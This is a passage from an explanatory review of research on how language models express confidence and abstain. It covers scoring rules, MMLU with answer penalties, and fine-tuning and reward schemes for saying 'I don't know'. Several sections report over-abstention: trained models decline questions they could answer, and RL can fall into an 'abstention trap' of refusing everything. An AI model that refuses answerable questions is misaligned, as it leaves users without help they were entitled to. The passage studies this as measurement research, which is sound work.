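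With *n* = 1, they all count equally. Suppose an answer has confidence *q*, so that its stated chance of being wrong is *u* = 1 − *q*. Users whose γ is below *u* abstain and pay γ, which adds up to *u*²/2. The others accept the answer and pay 1 if it is wrong, which adds up to 1 − *u*. ECUAS doubles these amounts so that an answer with zero confidence always costs 1. The result is

cost of a correct answer = *u*² = (1 − *q*)²

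cost of a wrong answer = *u*² + 2(1 − *u*) = 1 + *q*²

A model's cost is lowest when it is sure of its right answers and unsure of its wrong ones. These costs form a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the lowest expected cost by reporting its true chance of being right. The five answers in the table have an average cost of 0.58. Halving the confidences raises the average to 0.65, so ECUAS reflects this change, while AURC does not.

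Setting *n* = 0 gives more weight to users for whom an abstention does little harm compared with an error. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence then receives a penalty of 4.6, compared with 2.0 when *n* = 1. Estienne and colleagues recommend *n* = 0 where errors would do serious harm. When *n* is very large, ECUAS is close to the plain error rate.

On TriviaQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's stated confidence and the probability of its exact words had almost the same AURC (0.024 and 0.025). But their ECUAS scores with *n* = 0 were 0.46 and 0.27, so stated confidence was much worse when taken at face value.

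Estienne and colleagues accept that ECUAS may not suit users who pick a cut-off by testing it on questions with known answers, because these users don't need confidences that work as probabilities. A semantic entropy of 0.90, for example, is not a probability, but users can still find a good cut-off for such scores. For users who want a probability, the researchers' theory supports grouping answers by meaning. In the film example, the right confidence for *The Guns of Navarone* is the 60% share of all its wordings, not the 30% share of the most common one.

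### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

Abstaining makes sense when a model lacks the answer, but models also miss questions that they usually get right. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separated the two cases for three small open models. They took six answers to each question, labelled the question unknown to the model if none was correct and known if all six were, and set aside the rest.

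They then asked the known questions again with different prompts. Three fairly mild prompts asked for factual and precise answers, added a persona, or described a student who only needed to pass a test. These produced wrong answers to between 4% and 6% of the known TriviaQA questions. A fourth prompt, which included three questions with false answers, raised the share to between 11% and 18%. Even when asked for factual answers, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear, which was correct, to the Arctic fox.

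Adding an instruction to be factual regardless of any problems in the text corrected 9% to 49% of the errors on known TriviaQA questions, depending on the model and prompt, but at most about 3% of the errors on unknown ones. This supports improving the prompt for known questions and abstaining or looking up the answer for unknown ones. However, "known" here only means that the model answered correctly six times with one kind of prompt. A confidence score measured with one prompt may likewise be misleading for another.

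### Signals inside the model

Since 2025, researchers have also looked for the internal signals that determine whether a model answers or abstains. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA questions and recorded their confidence. They then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. The models abstained more when their earlier confidence was low, and confidence had roughly ten times as much effect as other factors such as the question's topic.

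To test whether confidence was the cause, they averaged Gemma 3 27B's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its next word, over 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted the average over 25 low-confidence ones. Adding this difference to the activations on new questions made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more. A fifth model rarely used the option to abstain, doing so on only 4% of questions, which was too few to analyse.

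A model can sound sure of each answer even when its answers to the same question differ in meaning, so the doubt it expresses in words is only partly related to its semantic entropy. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found a single direction in the activations that controls how hesitant a reply sounds. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between expressed doubt and semantic entropy was 0.59 on TriviaQA but only 0.05 on PopQA, which has more obscure questions.

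Ji and colleagues then adjusted the activations so that expressed doubt matched semantic entropy more closely. On TriviaQA, Llama's wrong answers fell from 23.3% to 21.2% of all questions, abstentions rose from 5.4% to 8.2%, and correct answers fell from 71.3% to 70.6%. Some of the remaining wrong answers now expressed doubt, so confident errors fell further, to 19.0%. On PopQA, wrong answers fell by about ten points, but abstentions rose by 13 points.

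Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, offer an explanation of why models answer when they should abstain. Just before a model writes its first word, they compare the highest score it gives to any word that begins an answer with the highest score it gives to any word that begins an abstention. Across ten models, this comparison predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in about 98% of cases. The answer score was higher on 27% of unanswerable questions.

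The researchers traced the preference to about 5% of each model's components. Those that push towards answering tend to act early, while those that push towards abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. A small classifier trained on the activity of these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12 percentage points more often than the models did. The tests used questions that have no answer or came without a document needed to answer them, so the results may not apply to trivia that a model has failed to learn.

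### Answers that are consistently wrong

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that a model makes every time, as Farquhar and colleagues say themselves. They designed the method for "confabulations", wrong answers that change from one sample to the next, and not for mistakes learned from false training text.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested error detection on TriviaQA with four open models. They took 15 extra samples for each wrong answer and called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.52 on self-consistent errors, about the same as guessing, compared with 0.91 or 0.92 on other errors. The low score is almost unavoidable because self-consistent errors have the lowest possible entropy, so no correct answer can have lower entropy.

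The other methods also did worse, but not as badly. P(True) fell from 0.80–0.85 to 0.68–0.75, and a classifier trained on the model's activations fell from 0.91–0.96 to 0.79–0.86. Larger models made far fewer of the errors that vary between samples, but about as many self-consistent ones, so as models grow, repeated sampling misses a larger share of their errors.

A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, because different models often make different ones. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. When Tan and colleagues ran each answer through a second model and added its activations to the classifier, the AUROC on self-consistent errors rose to between 0.85 and 0.93.

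## Multiple-choice questions with an option to decline

Multiple choice avoids the problem of one answer having many wordings. The model replies with a single letter, so researchers can measure its confidence in each option from the probabilities it gives to A, B, C and D. Grading is also simple because it requires no list of aliases or model judge.

Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models were well calibrated on questions in this format. Models further trained with reinforcement learning gave probabilities that were too extreme, but flattening them all by the same amount largely fixed this.

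### MMLU

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the best-known test of this kind. Students collected its 15,908 questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Some need calculation or reasoning, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean the model lacks a fact.

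Each question has four options. The prompt can include up to five solved examples and ends with "Answer:". The letter with the highest probability counts as the model's reply. The score is the share of questions answered correctly, so random guessing gets about 25%. GPT-3 got 43.9%, and people recruited online without special training got 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would get about 90%. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) reports 93.8% for GPT-5 on a sample of 1,000 questions.

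### A fifth option and a penalty

Standard MMLU gives the model no way to abstain. Researchers can add a fifth option meaning "I don't know", as Kang, Wallace and colleagues did when fine-tuning a model in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). Researchers can also deduct points for wrong answers, as some school and university examinations do, and give zero points for abstaining.

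A common penalty for a four-option question is one third of a point. A blind guess has a 1 in 4 chance of being right, so its expected score is

plain scoring: ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0 = 0.25

with the penalty: ¼ × 1 − ¾ × ⅓ = 0

With *n* options, a penalty of 1/(*n* − 1) has the same effect. Suppose a model knows 60 answers out of 100 and guesses blindly at the rest. It scores 70 on average under plain scoring, but 60 with the penalty. Guessing still pays if the model can rule out some options:

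| Options ruled out | Chance of being right | Plain scoring | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| One | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Two | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

This penalty gives a well-calibrated model no reason to abstain. The probabilities of the four options add up to 100%, so the most likely option has at least a 25% chance of being right, and 25% is the confidence threshold for answering under this rule. A test must use a larger penalty, such as a full point, to reward abstention.

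*Check The Scoreboard* applied the one-third penalty to 31 models on MMLU. GPT-5's score fell from 93.8% to 92.0%. If it had kept the same answers and never abstained, it would have scored 91.7%, so the penalty seems to have changed its behaviour very little. Command R+, an older open model from Cohere, abstained more than any other model, and its score fell from 75.1% to 61.8%. With the same answers and no abstentions it would have scored 66.8%, so abstaining probably lowered its score.

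The paper also tried confidence-based marking, another scheme from education, in which the model states low, medium or high confidence with each answer. A correct answer earns 1, 2 or 3 points, and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected scores are *p*, 4*p* − 2 and 9*p* − 6. Medium confidence is therefore best when *p* is between 67% and 80%, and high confidence is best above that. Neither this scheme nor the penalty changed the ranking of the models much.

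### When none of the options is right

The probabilities for A to D show which option a model ranks highest, but not whether it would judge that option correct if it were shown alone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply, and even their largest model chose the new option too rarely. Showing it 20 worked examples did not help. The model's probabilities for D were much better calibrated when D was an ordinary answer, so the letter itself was not the cause.

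*Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) introduced a larger test called Abstain-QA, with 2,900 questions: 1,000 from MMLU, 1,000 based on PopQA and 900 about Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India. Each question has five options in random order, one of which is "I Don't Know/None of the above". In half the questions, the researchers replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, so the model should abstain.

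They tried several prompts. The plain prompt showed the abstention option without comment, while another warned that wrong answers could have bad consequences. They also tested whether it helped to have the model reason step by step before answering. These are some of the MMLU results for GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral 7B, a small open model (the last column is calculated from the paper's other figures):

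| Model and prompt | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, plain | 77.0% | 26.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, warning | 75.0% | 38.6% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, warning and reasoning | 79.2% | 59.0% | 7.8% |
| Mistral 7B, plain | 46.6% | 18.6% | 9.2% |
| Mistral 7B, warning | 26.6% | 71.4% | 57.0% |

The warning and the reasoning together made GPT-4 Turbo abstain much more often on unanswerable questions, with few unnecessary abstentions. The warning alone made Mistral 7B abstain on most questions, whether or not they were answerable. Abstention also varied greatly by subject. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 Turbo abstained on 83.6% of the unanswerable questions from PopQA but only 32.8% of the unanswerable ones about Carnatic music.

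Abstain-QA's fifth option combines "none of the above", which means that no listed option is correct, with "I don't know", which means that the model doesn't know the answer. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) compared the two as stopping choices on questions with several correct answers, which three small models answered by picking options one at a time. The models tended to pick too many options when the stopping choice was "I don't know" rather than "none of the above", but the difference was small.

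### Tests on newer models

A model might choose a wrong option because it never knew the right answer. To account for this, Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, also separately analysed the questions that each model had solved. They used mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. They asked each question several times with its original options, then removed the correct one and asked again. This time, they told the model to abstain if no option was valid, and that it would score 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

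GPT-5 got 98.3% of the original questions right. When the correct option was removed, it still chose a wrong one on 10.2% of the questions it had solved every time. The figure was 9.1% for Gemini 3.0 Flash and 19.4% for Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 12.8% of the mathematics questions it had solved, but on 42.2% of those from a smaller set covering many MMLU subjects. The two sets also differ in other ways, including the number of options, so the subject may not explain the whole gap.

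The size of the penalty made almost no difference. GPT-5-mini's rate stayed at about 13% whether a wrong answer lost half a point, one point or two. But these penalties give thresholds of only 11% to 33%, so the experiment does not show how models respond to higher ones. The instructions mattered more. When the prompt gave the penalty but left out that every option might be wrong, GPT-5-mini's rate rose to 23.5% and Gemini 3.0 Flash's to 31.2%.

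The way a prompt offers abstention can matter even more, so an abstention rate means little unless the format is reported with it. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) removed the correct answers from some questions about reading passages and asked the same questions in different formats. When the instructions allowed the reply "none", Qwen3-8B, a small open model, still chose a wrong option on 97.5% of the questions with no correct answer. When "none of these" appeared as one of the options, that rate fell to 45.7%, but the model also declined 18.9% of the questions that did have a correct answer.

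Researchers can check whether an abstention was justified by asking the model to answer anyway. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), a model that chose "E. Unknown" had to choose again from the original four options. The second prompt also included an instruction to pay more attention and a statement that the question could be answered by reasoning, so a correct second answer might reflect extra effort rather than knowledge the model already had when it abstained.

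In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar check on free-form PopQA questions, asking for a best guess after each abstention. When GPT-5 mini was allowed to say "I don't know", it abstained on 88% of the questions it would have got wrong, but also on 53% of those it would have got right. Zong and colleagues also tried telling the model how many points each outcome would earn, and found that the reward for abstaining had more effect than the other parts of their prompt. Their main scheme gave 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, which sets the threshold for answering at 70%, much higher than in Kim and Jung's test.

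### What the format hides

Recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. A model that could not name the commando film inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign might still pick *The Guns of Navarone* from four titles, or reach it by ruling out the other three. Listing the options therefore raises accuracy, but it also distorts the measurement of abstention, because the options give the model a reason to answer questions it might decline in free form.

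Eltahir and colleagues measured how much models gain from ruling out options. They took three MMLU-Pro questions at a time, put all 30 options in one list and asked the model to match each question to its answer. A model that recognises the right answers should score just as well on this test, as long as no other option in the list also fits. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 89.8% to 88.6%, but Gemma 4 26B, a smaller open model, fell from 72.5% to 51.8%. The longer list probably didn't cause the drop, because in a similar test on reading passages, models did at least as well as on ordinary multiple choice when the extra options came from unrelated questions.

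Models can also answer some items correctly without seeing the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) filtered a set of legal questions until Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 20.4% right from the options alone, but GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% right the same way. Clues in the options mainly inflate accuracy, but they can also affect abstention by making a model confident about a question it could not otherwise answer.

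The order of the options can also change accuracy. In the same legal test, Llama 3.1 8B got 29.2% right without the questions, but only because it chose A on 92% of the items and A was correct on 29%. Madhusudhan and colleagues compared placing the correct answer first or last with placing it in the middle. With the plain prompt, the outer positions raised accuracy on answerable questions by two points for GPT-4 Turbo and five for Mistral 7B. They call the effect on abstention negligible. However, when GPT-4 Turbo also had to state its confidence, it abstained on 28.8% of the unanswerable questions in one arrangement and 20.2% in the other. If the abstention option always has the same letter, a preference for or against that letter can be mistaken for a tendency to abstain or answer.

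Finally, some of the answer keys are wrong. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error. Some questions are unclear, some have no correct option or more than one, and some have the wrong answer marked as correct. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked had an error. Llama 3.1 405B's virology score rose from 57% to 93% when they counted only the questions without errors.

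These errors make high MMLU scores hard to compare. A model that got every sound question right and every faulty one wrong would score about 93.5%, almost the same as GPT-5's 93.8%. However, models sometimes give the same wrong answer as the key, and Gema and colleagues suggest that they may have memorised it from their training text.

Errors in questions and answer keys also distort measurements of abstention. If a question has no correct option, a model that correctly abstains gets no credit. If the key is wrong, a researcher who removes the option marked correct leaves the real answer in the list, and a model that chooses it is marked as failing to abstain. The same happens when a question has two correct options and the researcher removes only one. Kim and Jung tried to screen out questions where a remaining option might be valid, which reduced their set of MMLU questions from 400 to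 340.

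## An experiment in training models to say "I don't know"

Prompts can make a model abstain more often, but the effect depends heavily on the wording. Developers can instead fine-tune the model on questions whose target reply is "I don't know". To investigate what a model learns from such examples, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned several copies of Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, varying only the replies or rewards attached to certain training questions.

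The researchers first had to find out which questions the model could not answer. They showed the pretrained model a few worked examples and then the question. For each TriviaQA training question, they sampled 12 answers and classed the question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. For MMLU, they scored each question as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct letter, and classed questions with scores above 0.36 (probabilities below about 70%) as unfamiliar.

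Both cut-offs for unfamiliar questions are loose, since they include a TriviaQA question that the model gets right five times out of 12 and an MMLU question on which it gives the right letter a 60% probability. The test results don't depend on the cut-offs in the same way, because Kang and colleagues plotted the results against the full range of scores.

### The blind-guess hypothesis

Fine-tuning makes the target reply to each training question more likely. This is easy for familiar questions, because pretraining has already linked them to their answers. Unfamiliar questions lack that link, but the model can still improve on them as a group by learning what their target replies tend to be.

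Kang and colleagues hypothesize that the model learns the single guess that works best across all its unfamiliar training questions, regardless of their content, and falls back on that guess when it later gets an unfamiliar question.

Which guess is best depends on the type of training. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model's loss on an example is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability it gives to the target reply. Suppose the target is B for half of the unfamiliar questions and C for the other half. A model that can't tell them apart has an average loss of

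−½ ln *q*(B) − ½ ln *q*(C)

Giving each of the four letters a probability of 25% makes the average loss ln 4, or about 1.39. Giving B and C 50% each makes it ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the lowest possible value. The best blind guess therefore matches the mix of replies in the unfamiliar examples. In reinforcement learning, it is whichever reply earns the highest average reward on those examples.

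If the hypothesis is right, developers can choose how a model responds to questions it can't answer by changing the replies paired with unfamiliar questions in its training data.

### Changing the training answers

Kang and colleagues compared two models on MMLU. One was trained on questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over A to D. The other had the same training set, except that the targets for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities moved towards 25% for each letter, and the second model's towards 50% each for B and C.

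On TriviaQA, they compared three ways of labelling the training questions:

| Training replies | Replies to unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | Mostly wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the correct answer for the rest | Mostly "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" for the same number of questions, chosen at random | A mixture of wrong answers and "I don't know" |

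The random labels are a control, because the model in the second row might have become cautious simply from having "I don't know" so often in its training data. The model trained with random labels had the phrase just as often in its data, but used it at about the same rate on familiar and unfamiliar questions. To learn when to abstain, a model needs "I don't know" attached to the questions that it can't answer.

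The guesses on open-ended questions are probably partly informed. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from a model that had ordinary fine-tuning. Asked where Blaine Willenborg was born, it answered New York instead of Miami, and it gave music as the field of the physicist Lee DuBridge. Both answers are wrong, but the first is a place and the second is a field, so the model had used part of the question.

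Kang and colleagues tested only one small model, and the test questions came from the same collections as its training questions. They say that their account covers completely unfamiliar questions and that partly familiar ones need more study.

### Changing the rewards

The same idea applies to reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining earned −3 in one version and 0 in the other. With the formula for the confidence threshold, (*a* + *w*) / (*r* + *w*), these rewards give

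abstaining earns −3: (−3 + 3) / (2 + 3) = 0

abstaining earns 0: (0 + 3) / (2 + 3) = 0.6

Under the first reward, a model should always answer. Under the second, it should answer only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right. A random guess on MMLU is right a quarter of the time, so its average reward is ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 3 = −1.75. This is better than the −3 for abstaining under the first reward but worse than the 0 for abstaining under the second. A blind guess on TriviaQA is almost never right, so its average reward is close to −3, only slightly better than abstaining under the first reward.

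As predicted, on both tests, models trained with the first reward guessed more as questions became less familiar, while models trained with the second abstained more. Kang and colleagues did not measure whether the change came at the predicted threshold of 60% confidence.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the models to abstain on 50% of MMLU questions and 40% of TriviaQA questions, so there were some abstentions to reward.

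Reward models can also end up guessing, because they have to score answers to unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to give 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones. In the training data, half the answers to familiar questions were correct. The answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct for one reward model and all wrong for another. On unfamiliar test questions, the first tended to give high scores even to wrong answers, and the second tended to give low scores even to correct ones. Training a language model with the first kind of reward model could lead it to make things up, a problem Kang and colleagues went on to study in longer texts.

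### New facts can damage old ones

An alternative to teaching a model to abstain is to teach it the correct answer to every question. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, 2024) tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S and questions built from Wikidata facts. They collected 170 answers to each question and called a fact unknown if none was correct.

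The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. In one experiment, half of the training facts were unknown. Accuracy on new questions peaked at 43.0%, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes through the training set, it had learned all the training facts, and its accuracy had fallen to 38.8%. Another model, trained only on unknown facts, fell from a peak of 95.6% to 55.8% after 50 passes on the test facts that the pretrained model had known best.

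Learning unknown facts about the locations of places also lowered the model's accuracy on unrelated questions, such as who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was probably learning to give answers it had no basis for.

In a later paper, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) point to a different cause. They taught models that made-up places were in real countries. Some places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the city-like names but by no more than 4 points with the codes. If the cause were a general habit of guessing, accuracy should have fallen by similar amounts in both cases. The researchers argue instead that the new facts interfere with what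 the model has stored about similar names.

Their remedy is self-distillation, which penalises the model if its output probabilities move away from those of a copy saved early in training. In their main experiment, this reduced the drop in accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. These results concern facts that a model knew and then lost, so they don't test Kang and colleagues' hypothesis, which is about questions the model could never answer.

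### What abstention labels cost

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". Precision on attempted questions rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, and further training no longer reduced it. But the model answered only 58.7% of questions, so it got 36% of all questions right instead of 43%.

In R-Tuning, Zhang and colleagues ask the pretrained model each training question once and label the question certain if the model answers correctly and uncertain if it doesn't. In the main version, every training example keeps its correct answer, followed by "I am sure" for certain questions or "I am unsure" for uncertain ones. In another version, phrases such as "It is not known" replace the answers to uncertain questions.

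The table shows the effect of replacing answers, as a share of all questions. The figures for models that abstain are each paper's precision multiplied by its attempt rate. ParaRel is a set of questions about simple facts, such as a person's citizenship.

| Test and model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, topics seen in training, LLaMA-13B | Answers only | 67% | 33% | 0% |
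| | With abstentions | 38% | 6% | 56% |
| ParaRel, new topics, LLaMA-13B | Answers only | 42% | 58% | 0% |
| | With abstentions | 23% | 7% | 70% |
| MMLU, LLaMA-7B | Answers only | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| | With abstentions | 4% | 5% | 90% |
| Wikidata facts, PaLM 2-S | Answers only | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| | With abstentions | 36% | 22% | 41% |

On ParaRel's seen topics, the model lost about one correct answer for every wrong answer it avoided. If a correct answer earns one point, this raises the total score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about one point. For PaLM 2-S, the penalty only has to be more than about a fifth of a point.

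The MMLU result is better than it looks, because abstaining on most of these questions was appropriate. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-7B got only 27% of them right, hardly more than the 25% expected from random guessing.

In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured unnecessary abstentions directly. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question from Llama-2-7b-chat and called a question known only if all ten were right. By this standard, 45% of the test questions were known. They trained the model to answer known questions with one of its own correct answers, and all others with a fixed statement that it didn't know.

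After fine-tuning, the model answered 29% of the test questions correctly and only 6% wrongly. But it also abstained on more than two in five of the known questions, or 19% of all questions. When told to say "I don't know" if it didn't know, the original model answered 37% correctly but abstained on far fewer of the unknown questions.

Cheng and colleagues reduced this over-abstention by training the model on pairs of replies, a method called direct preference optimisation. The model learned to prefer the correct answer over "I don't know" for known questions, and the reverse for unknown ones. Correct answers rose to 39%, while abstentions on unknown questions fell from 46% to 39% of the test set.

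The experiment's overall score, the "truthful rate", is the share of questions that the model either answers correctly or abstains on when it doesn't know the answer. It was 67% with the prompt alone, 75% after fine-tuning and 78% after preference training. A model that always abstained would score 55%, so interpreting these figures also requires the share of correct answers.

Cheng and colleagues also trained Llama on labels that described what other models knew. With labels from Baichuan2-7B, Llama answered only 9% of questions correctly and needlessly abstained on 36%. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that the labels must match the model, but it is weaker evidence because Baichuan's labels also included more abstentions, whereas Kang and colleagues kept the number of abstentions the same.

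### Rewarding abstention

Since 2025, several groups have used reinforcement learning to reduce over-abstention. They usually sample multiple replies to each question and make those that score above average more likely. If only a correct answer earns a reward, a wrong answer and an abstention score the same, so the model never learns to prefer abstaining.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, giving it 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Before training, the model got 40% right and 45% wrong in the closed-book test. When the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, it got 43% right and 57% wrong, and never abstained. With the three-way reward, it got 39% right and 16% wrong, so it avoided most of its original errors and still answered almost as many questions correctly.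 With R-Tuning, it got 26% right and 40% wrong.

The reward for abstaining sets the threshold. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, an abstention reward of *a* puts the threshold at (*a* + 1) / 2. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tried several values on multiple-choice medical questions with two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B. The table combines their results with those from *TruthRL*, where the model also received search results:

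| Model | Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| | 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| | 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |
| Qwen-3-4B | −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| | 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| | 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
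| | −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% |
| | 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% |
| | 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Jha and colleagues used only about 100 test questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's sudden change is far too large to be chance. The threshold formula suggests an explanation. Granite originally got 47% of the questions right. If it can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, it should give every answer a 47% chance of being right, and so answer everything when the threshold is 37.5% and nothing when it is 50%. This is close to what happened. Qwen originally got 67.5% right, so even a 65% threshold did not make it abstain on everything.

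*TruthRL* describes a reward of 0 for abstaining as the best balance. But its main score is correct answers minus wrong ones, which also gives 0 for abstaining, so the comparison favours the reward that matches the score. If each abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score higher than the one trained with a reward of 0, by 51.6 to 49.2.

Reinforcement learning can also fail to teach abstention because the model never tries it. Granite initially abstained on 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems, and Jha and colleagues found that training with rewards alone reduced this to zero. They then tried fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning, using "I don't know" as the reply to a random 30% of questions. The resulting model abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong. The model trained with rewards alone got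 66% right and 34% wrong, so abstaining reduced correct answers by 31 percentage points and errors by only 8.

The model did even worse with labels based on its own mistakes, getting 21% right and 34% wrong. This seems to contradict Kang and colleagues, but the model abstained about 60% of the time after fine-tuning on these labels, compared with about 30% after fine-tuning on random labels. Jha and colleagues think reinforcement learning could not undo so much abstention.

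The opposite failure is a model that abstains on everything. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, call this the "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of replies contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining scores above average and becomes more common, even on questions the model could have learned to answer. If every reply becomes an abstention, all the scores are equal and learning stops. In one of their runs with the three-way reward, the model quickly reached 100% abstention.

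KARL bases the reward on the group of replies sampled for each question. If at least one reply is correct, correct answers earn 1, and wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. Early in training, half of the questions use a plain right-or-wrong reward instead, to encourage the model to answer.

This reward has a drawback for users who need to avoid errors. If one reply in a group is right and the rest are wrong, abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer, so KARL encourages the model to answer questions it usually gets wrong.

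A reward can also encourage accurate confidence instead of abstention. *Rewarding Doubt* (2026), which *TruthRL* cites, takes this approach. A simple method is to subtract the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), as in the Brier score. A model with a 40% chance of being right loses 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24 on average if it states 40%, and 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.6 × 0.9² = 0.49 if it states 90%. The average penalty is smallest when the stated confidence matches the actual chance of being right. Users can then choose how confident the model must be before they accept an answer, without retraining it.

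### Abstaining on new kinds of question

Zhang and colleagues describe abstaining as a "meta-skill" that carries over from one task to another. Their evidence includes tests on questions with no answer, such as why mice can catch cats. LLaMA-13B declined to answer 96% of the questions in one such set after R-Tuning, compared with 6% after ordinary fine-tuning. But none of the questions in the set had an answer, so a model that abstained on everything would have scored 100%.

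Tests with answerable questions give a less favourable picture. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions and then tested it on TriviaQA, on biomedical questions from BioASQ and on multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge. Each cell gives the percentages of correct and wrong answers, and the remainder are abstentions:

| Training | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | BioASQ | ARC-Challenge |
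|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 / 55 | 72 / 27 | 56 / 44 | 82 / 18 |
| R-Tuning | 25 / 18 | 55 / 9 | 28 / 7 | 10 / 2 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56 / 44 | 77 / 23 | 66 / 34 | 82 / 18 |
| Three-way reward | 35 / 12 | 61 / 6 | 39 / 4 | 72 / 10 |
| KARL | 43 / 17 | 68 / 9 | 58 / 10 | 80 / 11 |

After R-Tuning, the model abstained on 88% of the science questions, although it had originally got 82% of them right. Training with the three-way reward carried over better but still lowered accuracy on BioASQ by 17 points. KARL stayed within four points of the original model's accuracy on every test and made far fewer errors. However, training with the right-or-wrong reward shows how much more the model could get right if it always answered. On Natural Questions, KARL's accuracy was 14 points lower than with that reward, and its error rate was 27 points lower.

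The three-way reward did better in *TruthRL*, which used the same model but trained it on CRAG. In the closed-book test on Natural Questions, accuracy stayed at 44% while wrong answers fell from 49% to 31%. How much accuracy a model loses with this reward therefore seems to depend partly on the training questions and settings.

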